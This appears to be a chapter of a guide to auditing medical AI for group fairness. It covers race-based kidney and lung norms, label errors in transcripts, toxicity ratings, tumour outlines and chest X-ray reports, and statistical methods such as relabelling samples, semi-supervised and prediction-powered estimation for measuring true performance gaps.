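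In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran's Title VI case against UNOS to go ahead (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). That month a federal judge in Los Angeles was considering whether a case against UNOS and the hospital Cedars-Sinai could proceed on behalf of thousands of patients (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*). UNOS has argued in a proposed class action that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate kidney scores (Law360, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*). The cases depend partly on who is responsible for a reference that one organisation accepted and others calculated.

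McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the 2021 CKD-EPI equation unevenly in the five years since its publication. Adoption is further behind for decisions about medicines. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations asked hospitals to use race-free estimates for these decisions instead of Cockcroft-Gault, a much older creatinine formula. In July the foundation set up a group to help hospitals switch.

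One patient's record may therefore contain estimates from several equations. A fall from 21 to 20 could mean that the kidneys got worse or that the laboratory switched equations. NIDDK asks laboratories to say which equation they used. Where they have not, an auditor can recalculate every estimate from the original creatinine result, age and sex. The race multiplier can also persist in risk scores built on old records and in the answers of chatbots trained on old textbooks.

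### Lung function and the norm for healthy people

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, both in total and in the first second. A tall young man will normally blow out more than a short older woman, so doctors compare each result with a norm:

**Percent predicted = measured volume / predicted volume for a healthy person × 100**

The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published norms in 2012 that depend on age, sex, height and race, with separate versions for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people and an average for everyone else. In 2022 it released a norm without race, which uses the same data but weights them so that each of the four groups counts equally. The American and European professional societies for lung medicine now recommend only the 2022 norm.

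On average, healthy Black volunteers blow out less air than white volunteers of the same age, sex and height. If this is harmless variation, like differences in height, then comparing Black patients with a white norm will make healthy people look ill. But if polluted air, dangerous work and poverty caused the difference, a separate Black norm will make damaged lungs look healthy. Both probably play a part, and the debate is over how much each contributes.

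The norm predicts how a person with diseased lungs would breathe if they were healthy, as Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) point out in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*. No instrument can measure this for an individual patient. Researchers used to check norms on healthy volunteers, but volunteers who don't smoke and have no diagnosis may still have breathed polluted air for years. The check also cannot work for a race-neutral norm, which is by design too high for some groups and too low for others.

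Both sides can find support in the history of race adjustment. Samuel Cartwright, a doctor who defended slavery, used a spirometer to claim that Black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20%. But in 1978 US safety regulators required a race adjustment in the lung tests of cotton workers so that employers would not use the results to turn away Black applicants. Hospitals were slower to adopt the practice. In a survey of 181 North American laboratories around 1990, 53% made no adjustment, and the professional societies did not recommend race-specific norms until 2005.

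### What changes with the norm

In 2024 a team led from Harvard Medical School published a comparison of the 2012 and 2022 norms, using data on 369,077 people from US health surveys, a large British research database, a US heart study and the US lung transplant waiting list. The team used one of the surveys to estimate how switching from the 2012 norm to the 2022 one would affect Americans aged 6 to 79.

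| Classification | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without blocked airways | 141% more findings | 69% fewer findings |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more people | 1.1 million fewer people |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | 754,000 more adults | 1.27 million fewer adults |
| Disability payments to veterans | $1.1 billion more a year | $0.5 billion less a year |

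The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job, and doctors do not diagnose lung disease from a spirometer alone. The direction of the changes is still clear. Under the new norm, more Black people would receive a diagnosis and compensation, but more would also be excluded from work.

These changes would greatly alter the results of most audits. Suppose an AI system reproduces the 2012 classification of low lung volume perfectly. An auditor using the 2012 norm would find no errors in either group. An auditor testing the same system on the same patients with the 2022 norm would find a sensitivity of only about 41% among Black people (100 of every 241 cases), if the 2022 cases include all the 2012 ones. Among white people, about 69% of the system's flags would be false alarms.

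### Testing the norms against later illness

Outcomes such as breathlessness, hospital admission and death do not depend on any norm, so researchers have used them to compare the two norms. The Harvard-led team calculated how often a person who later had a given outcome had a lower lung score than a person who did not (0.5 is no better than guessing). Switching norms changed this proportion very little, by between −0.008 and +0.011.

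This finding is weaker evidence for either norm than it seems. Within one racial group, changing the norm moves everyone's score in the same direction and leaves their order nearly unchanged, and the measure depends only on that order. The norms differed at a fixed cut-off. The 2022 norm identified more of the Black participants who had the outcomes but also flagged more who did not, while the opposite happened for white and Hispanic participants. Changing the norm was much like changing the threshold for each group.

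Adibi and Sadatsafavi show a more serious problem with this test. They added a deliberately bad norm that predicts the same healthy volume for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. They then compared how well each norm predicted death within ten years among people who smoked or had lung trouble. The 2012 norm scored 0.604, the 2022 norm 0.640 and the bad norm 0.787. The bad norm probably scored highest because it does not adjust for age, and old people blow out less air and die sooner. A norm can therefore predict death well without being a good guide to whether someone's lungs are healthy.

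Comparing people with equal scores is more informative, as it was for the care-management algorithm. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe several studies that did this. In 2012 Burney and Hooper found that Black and white people who blew out the same total volume had the same risk of death. Gaffney and colleagues later found that Black participants' higher death rate disappeared after adjustment for that volume, or for percent predicted under the white norm. Black people had a higher risk than white people with the same race-specific score, so those scores fail the test of sufficiency. The professional societies cited this research when they dropped the race-specific scores.

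But death has many causes. If Black participants also faced a higher risk of death from causes unrelated to their lungs, an equal death rate at the same lung volume would mean that their lungs were somewhat healthier than white participants' lungs. Outcomes more directly related to the lungs, such as breathlessness or deaths from lung disease, are less open to this objection. Studies of these outcomes found that race-specific norms predicted them no better, which is a reason to doubt the norms but doesn't show that they are wrong.

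### How much of the gap the neutral norm attributes to harm

Removing race from the norm does not remove the question of why the groups differ. The 2022 norm for a Black patient lies somewhere between the 2012 Black norm and the 2012 white norm. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated how far along it lies:

**Share = (2022 norm − 2012 Black norm) / (2012 white norm − 2012 Black norm)**

A share of zero would mean that the whole difference is harmless, and a share of 100% that harmful exposures caused all of it. In survey data that included 2,089 Black adults, the share that best matched the 2022 scores for the volume blown out in the first second was 62% for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults.

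An earlier study by the same two researchers and others estimated that social conditions explain 26.3% of the gap between Black and white Americans and 6.6% of the gap between Asian and white Americans. If those estimates are right, the 2022 norm overcorrects. But they include only the conditions covered by the survey, which may miss others such as the air people breathed as children, so the true share could be well above 26.3%. The 62% figure comes from the decision to give the four groups equal weight, not from an estimate of harm, and other weights would have produced a different figure.

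Suppose a Black man with chronic obstructive lung disease blows out 2.9 litres in the first second. The white norm for his age and height is 4.0 litres and the Black norm is 3.4. A doctor would grade his disease as mild at 80% of the norm or above and as moderate from 50% to 79%, so it is moderate by the white norm (about 73%) and mild by the Black norm (about 85%).

| Share of the gap attributed to harm | Predicted volume | Percent predicted | Grade |
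|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (2012 Black norm) | 3.40 litres | 85.3% | Mild |
| 26.3% (survey estimate) | 3.56 litres | 81.5% | Mild |
| 62% (2022 norm) | 3.77 litres | 76.9% | Moderate |
| 100% (2012 white norm) | 4.00 litres | 72.5% | Moderate |

### The dispute over which norm to use

Supporters of the race-neutral norm argue that a missed diagnosis delays treatment, and that the studies of later illness give no reason to set a lower expected lung function for Black patients. They also object to the racial categories, because some of the research centres behind the 2012 norms assigned one race to all their participants, and the data on Black people came only from the United States.

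Critics worry about healthy people being diagnosed with disease. A low score can also keep someone from getting a job or medical treatment. The Harvard-led team cites a study in which surgeons were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients when they saw race-neutral results. Some of those patients might have missed an operation that could cure them, while others might have avoided dangerous complications. Whether using race-neutral results helped depends on which score better predicts the risk of surgery.

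Adibi and Sadatsafavi think the choice of reference can depend on the use. Race-specific scores have about the same distribution in every group, so a cut-off for a job excludes similar shares of Black and white applicants. A given race-neutral score comes closer to indicating the same risk for everyone. As in the dispute over COMPAS, one score cannot meet both standards when the outcome is more common in one group. Adibi and Sadatsafavi consider race-neutral scores appropriate for medical care, but point out that employers and insurers use the same lung function test.

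A growing number of specialties and institutions have removed race from their clinical tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026). Besides the kidney and lung equations, these tools include calculators for heart disease risk and for vaginal birth after a caesarean. But two professional societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures, because removing it would have made predictions less accurate in a way they considered unfair to underserved groups. Making the change also takes time. DiMe, a digital medicine society, reports that five of eight institutions that had chosen to work on lung tests were still planning the change in 2024.

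Doctors and the public do not always agree on whether lung function norms should use race. In a survey of 66 US lung specialists, 64% preferred the race-neutral norm and 9% the race-specific one. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 28% preferred the neutral norm and 40% the race-specific one. Respondents were much more comfortable with a calculator that used race if their doctor explained why.

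### Auditing against a contested norm

An auditor of a lung model should start from the measured volumes, because a stored percent predicted already depends on a choice of norm. The auditor can then calculate the reference under the 2012 norms, the 2022 norm, and the white norm applied to everyone, and check whether the gap in the model's performance between groups changes. If the model misses Black patients more often under all three, that finding does not depend on which of them is used.

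If the finding changes, the auditor can repeat the equal-score comparison from the care-management case, using later breathlessness, loss of lung function, and hospital admission or death from lung disease as the outcomes. The comparison should stay within narrow age bands. Otherwise, the model could do well merely by detecting old age, as the deliberately bad norm did.

Outcomes still do not determine how much unexplained difference an employer or a hospital should accept as normal, so the auditor has to state that judgement along with the result. For example, the auditor could report that a model's sensitivity was equal in both groups under the 2022 norm, that using this norm in effect treats about 62% of the Black–white gap as harm, and that the model missed more white patients under the 2012 norms. A hospital that wants to find early disease and a fire service that is hiring could then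 reasonably choose different norms from the same figures.

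## Checking labels made by people and by software

Auditors test many AI systems against labels that a person or a program assigned, such as the transcript of a recording, the outline of a tumour or a diagnosis that software extracted from a doctor's report. They can't recalculate these labels with a formula, but they can have some of the cases relabelled by a more careful procedure and check whether the performance gap between groups remains.

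### Relabelling a sample

1. Draw a random sample of cases from each group, with extra cases from small groups. Include cases with every kind of original label.
2. Ask people with better information or more time to label them again, without seeing the old label, the model's output or, where possible, the person's group.
3. For each group, count how many labels changed and in which direction.
4. Score the same model outputs against the old and the new labels, and compare the gaps.

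The people relabelling should not see the old label, because they may simply approve it. The sample should include every kind of label, because rechecking only the people recorded as healthy shows how much illness the reference missed, but not how many healthy people it recorded as ill.

An auditor who counts the changed labels still needs to rerun the audit with the new ones. Even if the old labels are equally accurate in both groups, the measured gap will be wrong if the model shares the labellers' mistakes in one group but not in the other. A few hundred new labels leave wide margins of error, but the auditor can narrow these by combining the new labels with the original ones.

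### Transcribers who correct the speaker

Auditors of speech recognition compare the software's transcript with one that a person typed. The usual measure counts the differences:

**Word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words in the human transcript**

Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, tested speech recognition services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on recordings of 112 Indian students from towns and villages, all of whom spoke English as a second language. They hired freelance transcribers similar in background to the people Indian AI companies employ. Measured against these transcripts, the services made many more errors with rural speakers than with urban ones.

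The research team then cleaned the transcripts in two rounds. They first restored the speaker's own wording where transcribers had corrected the grammar or shortened a sentence, then added missing filler words such as "umm" and words the speaker had broken off. After the cleaning, the urban-rural gap disappeared.

The rural students made more grammatical mistakes, and the transcribers, who were from cities, corrected them despite instructions not to. The software transcribed what the students said. Suppose a student says "I am going to the market for buy the books" and the transcriber types "I am going to the market to buy books". Software that gets every word right differs from the nine-word transcript by one substituted word and one added word, so its word error rate is 22%.

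Mishra and Gorana show the gap in a chart, without a significance test, so its exact size is uncertain. Their explanation is convincing because the cleaning improved the results only for rural speakers. The right transcript also depends on the software's purpose. A company that makes subtitles may not want every "umm" transcribed, but it should apply the same rule to all speakers.

They had set out to repeat a 2020 American audit by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, in which five companies' services had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The Indian result does not show that the American gap was false, since that depends on how the American transcripts were made. Transcribers would have enlarged the gap if they "corrected" African American English, and hidden part of it if they misheard the same words as the software.

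Professional transcribers can misunderstand African American English. In 2019 Taylor Jones and colleagues played everyday sentences in the dialect to court reporters in Philadelphia. The reporters' accuracy fell well below the level their certification requires, and they often could not explain what the speaker meant.

Labels for offensive language have a similar problem. Also in 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that in several widely used collections of posts rated by people for toxicity, posts with features of African American English tended to have higher ratings. Models trained on these ratings were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in that dialect or its writer identified as African American. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was in. In 2022, Sap and other colleagues found that annotators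 who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

A model that copies the annotators' reactions will do well in an audit that uses their ratings as the reference, while a model that understands the dialect will seem to miss toxic posts. Asking more annotators like them to relabel the posts with the same instructions would probably repeat the error, so the auditor has to change the instructions, the annotators or both.

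### Tumour outlines drawn by software

Experts take a long time to outline a tumour on a three-dimensional scan, so many collections include outlines drawn by a program. MAMA-MIA, a collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients, has both expert and program outlines for every patient. The expert outlines come from 16 radiologists, and the program was trained on other data.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, compared the program's outlines with the experts' by age. They used the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. The score was lower for the youngest women (0.808) than for the oldest (0.861), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for which of the four source collections each scan came from.

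Pooling sources can hide differences between groups. In the same study, the share of outlines in the top quarter for quality differed between ethnic groups by only 3 percentage points in the whole collection, but by 10 points within one source. An auditor should therefore compare old and new labels separately for each hospital or data source, if there are enough cases.

In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), the same researchers repeated the audit. They trained one model on the experts' outlines, using 349 women from each age group, and scored its predictions against both the experts' and the program's outlines. They trained a second model on the program's outlines and scored its predictions against the experts' outlines.

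| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for scoring | Youngest | Middle | Oldest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Program's | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.0559 |
| Experts' | Experts' | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.0399 |
| Program's | Experts' | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.0661 |

The first two rows describe the same predictions, so the flawed reference alone enlarged the gap by 40%. Such a reference can also "mask" disparities, as the paper's discussion warns, but in these results it did the opposite. Training on the program's outlines did real harm, widening the gap measured against the experts' outlines by 66%, mainly because the score for the youngest women dropped the most.

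#### A program's outlines can also shrink the gap

On the neck scans in *False Confidence*, the model under audit scored too high against the program's outlines because both had learned from the same experts' outlines. The breast model, by contrast, scored too low against its program's outlines.

On a 100-point scale, the largest difference between age groups in the neck scans was 2.7 points when scored against the experts' outlines and 0.6 against the program's. Yet only the smaller gap looked statistically significant. None of the 63 tests found a significant difference against the experts' outlines, while 11 did against the program's, all of them for age. The researchers attribute this to the scores being about four times less scattered against the program's outlines, which makes a small difference easier to detect. But the gap shrank by about the same factor as the scatter, so this is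 probably not the whole explanation.

They advise auditors to report the size of a gap as well as its significance. They also suggest that a reference may be too close to the model if the model's scores against it are both much higher and much less scattered than its scores against expert labels.

### Thresholds chosen on mislabelled data

Most classifiers output a score, and developers use a separate set of labelled cases, the validation set, to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Wrong labels in that set can lead to a threshold that harms a group even if the model itself is good.

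Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested this with mammograms. Their model classified breast tissue as dense or not dense, and they grouped the images by which of three manufacturers made the scanner rather than by type of patient. For one manufacturer at a time, they changed the labels of 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories from "dense" to "not dense". They trained a model on the altered labels and set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense". They set the threshold once using correct validation labels and once using altered ones, and always measured sensitivity against the correct labels.

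| Scanner maker with altered labels | Share of images | Sensitivity for that maker, no labels altered | Threshold set on correct labels | Threshold set on altered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

The model still separated dense from other tissue well on Hologic images, and the loss of performance came from the threshold. About a fifth of the Hologic images labelled "not dense" were really dense, so a threshold that caught 90% of dense images and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would have had an apparent false positive rate of about 27%. To bring the apparent rate down to 10%, the threshold had to rise until the model missed almost half of the dense images. Sensitivity for the other two makers also fell by about 0.1, although their labels were correct.

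The smaller makers' images had little influence on the overall threshold. Their problem was that the model learned the wrong labels for their scanners, and correct validation labels could not fix that.

An auditor who finds low sensitivity in one group should therefore ask which labels the developer used to set the threshold. In the Hologic case, relabelling the validation set would have solved most of the problem without retraining the model. The experiment used invented errors at a single rate, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect in a real hospital.

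### The dispute over chest X-rays

A 2021 study reported that AI models for chest X-rays miss disease more often in groups that already get worse care. Critics argued that the labels were too unreliable to support that conclusion.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections totalling about 707,000 images. One label, "no finding", meant that the X-ray showed no disease. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of people with a recorded finding whom the model classified as having none. In the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups,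 such as Hispanic women.

The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. The researchers argued that random errors would have raised both rates, so this pattern pointed to selective underdiagnosis. They also warned that the program that extracted their labels from radiologists' reports had not been tested separately in each group, and that the reports could contain the radiologists' biases.

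Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) developed this warning into an objection in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. The researchers they criticized had split each collection at random into training and test images, so both parts had the same kinds of label errors. As in the invented examples earlier, such an audit can miss a gap in an unfair model or find one in a fair model. Interpreting the gap as underdiagnosis requires assuming that the test labels are right in every group. But then the training labels are right too, and the model could not have learned the bias from them.

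Their second objection is about differences in how often each group has no finding, not about wrong labels. In one of the collections, 7–9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on their race, compared with 14–21% of women under 40. A model learns that a doubtful image is more likely to be normal if the patient is young. With one threshold for everybody, it will miss more disease in young people and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern the original study took as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also criticised the study for leaving out other differences between the groups.

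Bernhardt and colleagues do not say that the models were fair, and they accept that patients may be harmed whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. A developer can correct for differences in how common disease is by adjusting thresholds or reweighting the data, but correcting wrong labels usually requires labeling the images again.

#### What a radiologist found

Some of the original researchers then checked the labels in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022). They asked a radiologist to read 1,200 reports from the Boston collection that the program had labelled "no finding", about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnic group. Only 64.1% of the labels were right. The program's accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnic group, but it was lowest for patients aged 80 or over and highest for those aged 18 to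 40.

This is evidence against bias by race or sex in the program itself, but 200 reports give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the check could have missed moderate differences. The result also leaves two parts of the dispute unresolved.

The radiologist reread only reports labelled "no finding", but the underdiagnosis rate is calculated among people labelled as having a finding. If many young patients with such labels were healthy, the models were right to classify them as normal, and the study counted these correct answers as missed disease. Rereading reports that the program had labelled as having a finding would have tested this.

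The radiologist also read only the reports and did not see the X-rays. The check could therefore find reports that the program misread, but not diseases that the original radiologist overlooked. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, that error is already in the reports, and a careful reading will reproduce it.

#### A test with radiologists' labels

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, avoided the labelling program. They took a model that had learned from pairs of X-rays and reports, without any disease labels, and tested it on 666 images that radiologists had labelled directly. Three other radiologists had also read these images. The model was about as accurate as these three overall, but its rate of missed disease differed more than theirs between sexes, races and age groups on the three findings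 in the main comparison.

The result makes it less likely that the labelling program explains the whole underdiagnosis pattern. But the reference also came from radiologists looking at the same images, so the three radiologists compared with the model may share the reference's errors and appear fairer than they are. The objection that disease is more common in some groups than in others also still applies, because the model used one threshold for all groups.

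### Finding suspect labels without clean ones

Relabelling is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to find bad labels using the existing data. The method in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, which detected the eroded face outlines described earlier, uses confident learning.

The researchers divide the images into five parts, train a model on four and use it to predict the fifth, then repeat this until every image has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Each prediction gives the probability that a pixel belongs to the object or to the background. For each class, the researchers average the model's confidence in that class over the pixels labeled with it. A pixel is suspect if the model assigns it to the other class with more than that class's average confidence. The researchers divide the number of suspect pixels by the area that the label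 and the prediction cover between them, and average the result for each group. They also check whether annotators tended to draw one group's outlines too wide or too tight.

The method works as long as the bad labels are a minority within the group. The table shows the results for the face images as the researchers eroded a growing share of the women's outlines and left the men's unchanged. The gap is the difference between men and women in the model's overlap with the reference, in percentage points.

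| Share of women's outlines eroded | Gap against the original outlines | Gap against the altered outlines | Suspected label errors, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 11.2 | 7.6% |
| 75% | 17.0 | 9.7 | 6.2% |
| 100% | 21.0 | 2.6 | 3.1% |

When half of the outlines were eroded, an ordinary audit would have found a gap twice as large as the true one. When all of them were eroded, it would have found almost no gap, although the model was far worse for women. The suspected error rate also fell nearly to its original level, because the model had learned to reproduce the smaller outlines. The method therefore works least well when the bias is most complete, since the model's predictions no longer differ from the biased labels.

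The check can also miss small errors. In a collection of cell images, the researchers gave one group outlines that were on average 4% larger, and that group's suspected error rate hardly changed.

The third difficulty is that a model's output also differs from correct labels when an image is hard. In a set of skin lesion photographs, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. Annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, but the lesions may also have been harder for the model to outline. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers recommend that experts inspect a sample before concluding that the labels are biased.

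Adebayo and colleagues instead rank training labels by their estimated effect on a group's calibration error, so a developer can recheck the most influential labels first. In tests, this ranking was 10–40% better than ranking by the model's ordinary training error at finding examples that would improve the measure.

Such rankings save work when the aim is to correct labels, but an auditor needs a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong in each group. The method puts cases at the top of the list because they look wrong, so their error rate will be far higher than the group's.

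### When experts are no better than the labels

Relabelling improves the reference labels only if the new labellers have better information than the old ones or make different mistakes. New labellers who look at the same X-ray often have no better information and make the same mistakes.

Experts who start from an existing label may leave its mistakes in place. For the neck scans, a researcher without medical training drew the "expert" outlines, and one of six radiologists then reviewed and revised each one. This is much quicker than drawing from scratch, but a radiologist may accept a slightly wrong boundary that they would not have drawn. The risk is greater if the first draft comes from a program related to the model under audit, because the model may make the same errors as the draft, and any that the experts didn't correct are then scored as correct.

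Experts can also find one group harder to label. Younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which makes the edge of a tumour difficult for both radiologists and software to find. Parikh and colleagues treat the experts' outlines as the truth because those outlines are probably the least affected, but they have no tissue samples to confirm this. If the experts were less accurate for younger women, the gap of 0.0399 would also be wrong, either too large or too small.

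Experts sometimes disagree because the instructions allow more than one answer. For example, some annotators outline skin lesions tightly and others leave a margin, and both can be reasonable. The auditor should check that the mix of styles is the same in every group. If most images of darker skin went to annotators who leave a margin, a model could seem less accurate on darker skin only because of who drew the outlines.

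For a dialect such as African American English, a linguist who knows it or a person who speaks it can say what a sentence means better than a certified court reporter who does not know the dialect.

Auditors can test the new labels by having two experts label the same cases independently and comparing how often they agree in each group. If the experts disagree more often about older patients, the new labels are less reliable for that group, and the auditor should be less certain about its result. The auditor can conclude less from agreement, because two experts with the same training can make the same mistake.

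The stronger check is an outcome that does not depend on anyone's reading of the image, such as a tissue sample or a later diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues used death in hospital and length of stay, taken from hospital records. Patients recorded as "Other" ethnicity were more likely to die and to have a long stay than other patients with the same "no finding" score. The original labels did not show this difference. Older patients also had longer stays at the same score, but a hospital may keep an older patient longer for reasons unrelated to the X-ray, so this difference could come from the care or from the labels.

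## Estimating the true gap from imperfect labels

A relabelled sample shows how often the reference was wrong in each group, but the auditor still has to estimate the true gap from those counts. This is easiest with accurate labels for at least some of the patients. An auditor who has only published error rates, or a second imperfect test, needs stronger assumptions. An auditor with none of these can only calculate a range for the gap.

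### Retesting a sample

In the hidden-gap example, the model seemed to catch 95% of cases in both groups but really caught 65% in group B. An auditor could discover this by retesting some of group B's patients with an accurate test. Suppose, in round numbers, that the model flagged 100 of the 940 patients recorded as healthy. The auditor retests all 100 and a random 210 of the other 840.

| Group B patients | Number | Retested | Cases found | Weight | Estimated cases |
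|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ill, flagged | 57 | – | – | – | 57 |
| Recorded as ill, not flagged | 3 | – | – | – | 3 |
| Recorded as healthy, flagged | 100 | 100 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Recorded as healthy, not flagged | 840 | 210 | 8 | 4 | 32 |

The 210 patients are a quarter of the 840, so each represents four patients. The model flagged 65 of an estimated 100 cases, a sensitivity of 65%, compared with the observed 95% (57 of 60). Without these weights, an auditor would count only 76 cases and get a sensitivity of 86%.

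The 65 flagged cases and the 3 recorded cases that the model missed are exact counts, so all of the sampling error comes from the estimate of 32. Eight cases in a random quarter of the 840 patients are consistent with a total of about 16 to 58, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 77% for the sensitivity. One more case among the 210 would have lowered the estimated sensitivity to 62.5%, and one fewer would have raised it to 68%.

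Retesting 420 of the 840 and finding 16 cases would narrow the interval to about 57% to 72%. These intervals apply only to the 1,000 patients in the audit, so an auditor predicting the model's sensitivity for future patients has to allow for further chance variation.

The auditor needs to do the same for group A, because they do not yet know that its reference is correct. Suppose they retest the 90 flagged patients recorded as healthy and a random 210 of the 810 unflagged ones, and find no cases. The sample could still have missed up to about 12 cases, so group A's sensitivity is between 85% and 95%. This interval does not overlap with group B's, so the auditor can conclude that the model works worse in group B, but cannot tell exactly how much worse.

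The calculation treats the 60 recorded cases in group B as correct. If the reference might also label healthy people as ill, the auditor should retest those 60 too, which costs little because there are so few.

### Filling in the missing labels

Accurate labels take a long time to produce. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, cite estimates of 2 to 15 minutes to label one medical image and up to 10 minutes for one hospital discharge summary, which several clinicians may have to read. The audited model's outputs take almost no effort to produce, and a hospital may have them for tens of thousands of patients. Semi-supervised methods combine a few labels with many of these outputs.

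For each group, the auditor does the following:

1. Obtain accurate labels for a random sample of patients.
2. Use the sample to fit a formula that estimates the probability that a patient is ill from the audited model's score and other information, such as age or sex.
3. Apply the formula to every unlabelled patient.
4. Add up the probabilities for the flagged patients and divide by the total for all patients. The result is the estimated sensitivity.

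Suppose a group has 10,000 unlabelled patients and the model flags 2,000 of them. If the formula gives the flagged patients an average probability of 30% and the others 2%, the group has about 600 flagged cases and 160 unflagged ones, so the sensitivity is about 600/760, or 79%.

This estimate is more precise than one from the labelled patients alone because a small sample can by chance contain too many or too few high-scoring patients. The 10,000 patients give the distribution of scores almost exactly, so the labels are needed only to estimate how likely illness is at each score.

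The formula in step 2 will rarely be exactly right, so Gao and Gronsbell include the model's score and its yes-or-no flag among the formula's inputs. The fitting procedure then makes the predicted number of cases in the labelled sample match the actual number, both among flagged patients and among the rest. The formula may still be wrong about individual patients, but its errors cancel out in the totals that determine sensitivity.

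An older method, from Ji and colleagues in 2020, instead assumes that the relationship between score and illness has a particular mathematical shape. Gao and Gronsbell simulated data that broke this assumption. With 400 labels, the older method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap in sensitivity about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, this fell to less than 40%, because the extra data narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the true gap.

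They also tried their method in two real audits, of a model that detects depression from hospital records and a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays.

| | Depression | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with accurate labels | 872 | 500 |
| Patients without labels | 28,766 | 64,740 |
| Groups compared | White and non-white patients | Men and women |
| Reduction in variance, gap in sensitivity | At least 43.5% | 61% |
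| Reduction in variance, gap in false positive rate | At least 43.5% | 49% |

The 49% follows from the variance ratio the paper reports, although its text gives 56%. A 43.5% reduction in variance makes a confidence interval about 25% narrower, roughly the same gain as labelling 1,540 patients instead of 872. In the depression audit, no method found a significant difference between the racial groups. In the X-ray audit, the semi-supervised estimate pointed to a possible difference in sensitivity between men and women.

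A narrower interval does not correct mistakes in the labels that the auditor treats as accurate. Radiologists labelled the 500 X-rays, and if they miss enlarged hearts more often in one sex, that error will carry over into the estimated gap even though the interval is narrower.

The labelled patients also have to be a random sample of the same pool as the unlabelled ones. Choosing a fixed number at random from each group is acceptable. The retest described above does not meet this condition, because the auditor retested every flagged patient but only a quarter of the others, so a semi-supervised estimate would need weights too. Intervals for very small groups can still be unreliable. In simulations with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should, as did intervals that used only the labels.

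#### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, works in a similar way but starts with the predictions of an existing model. To estimate how many people in a group are ill, the auditor calculates:

**Share ill = average prediction for the unlabelled patients + average of (true label − prediction) for the labelled patients**

Suppose a second AI model, separate from the one under audit, predicts that 8% of a group's 10,000 unlabelled patients are ill. Experts label another 400 patients and find 40 cases, where the second model predicted 30. The 10 missed cases are 2.5% of the sample, so adding 2.5 percentage points to the 8% gives an estimated illness rate of 10.5% for the group.

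The margin of error depends mainly on how often the experts and the second model disagree. If they disagree about 18 of the 400 patients, the margin is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for an estimate from the 400 labels alone. To estimate sensitivity, the auditor uses the same method to estimate the share of patients who are ill and the share who are both ill and flagged, then divides the second by the first.

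The labelled sample corrects bias in the predictions, but each group needs its own correction. If the second model underestimates illness by 1 percentage point in group A and by 4 points in an equally large group B, a shared correction of 2.5 points would lead to an overestimate of illness in group A and an underestimate in group B.

The recorded diagnoses can also serve as the predictions. An auditor who has a biased reference for everyone and accurate labels for a small random sample can therefore use the accurate labels to remove the estimate's bias and the biased reference to make it more precise.

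### Correcting with known error rates

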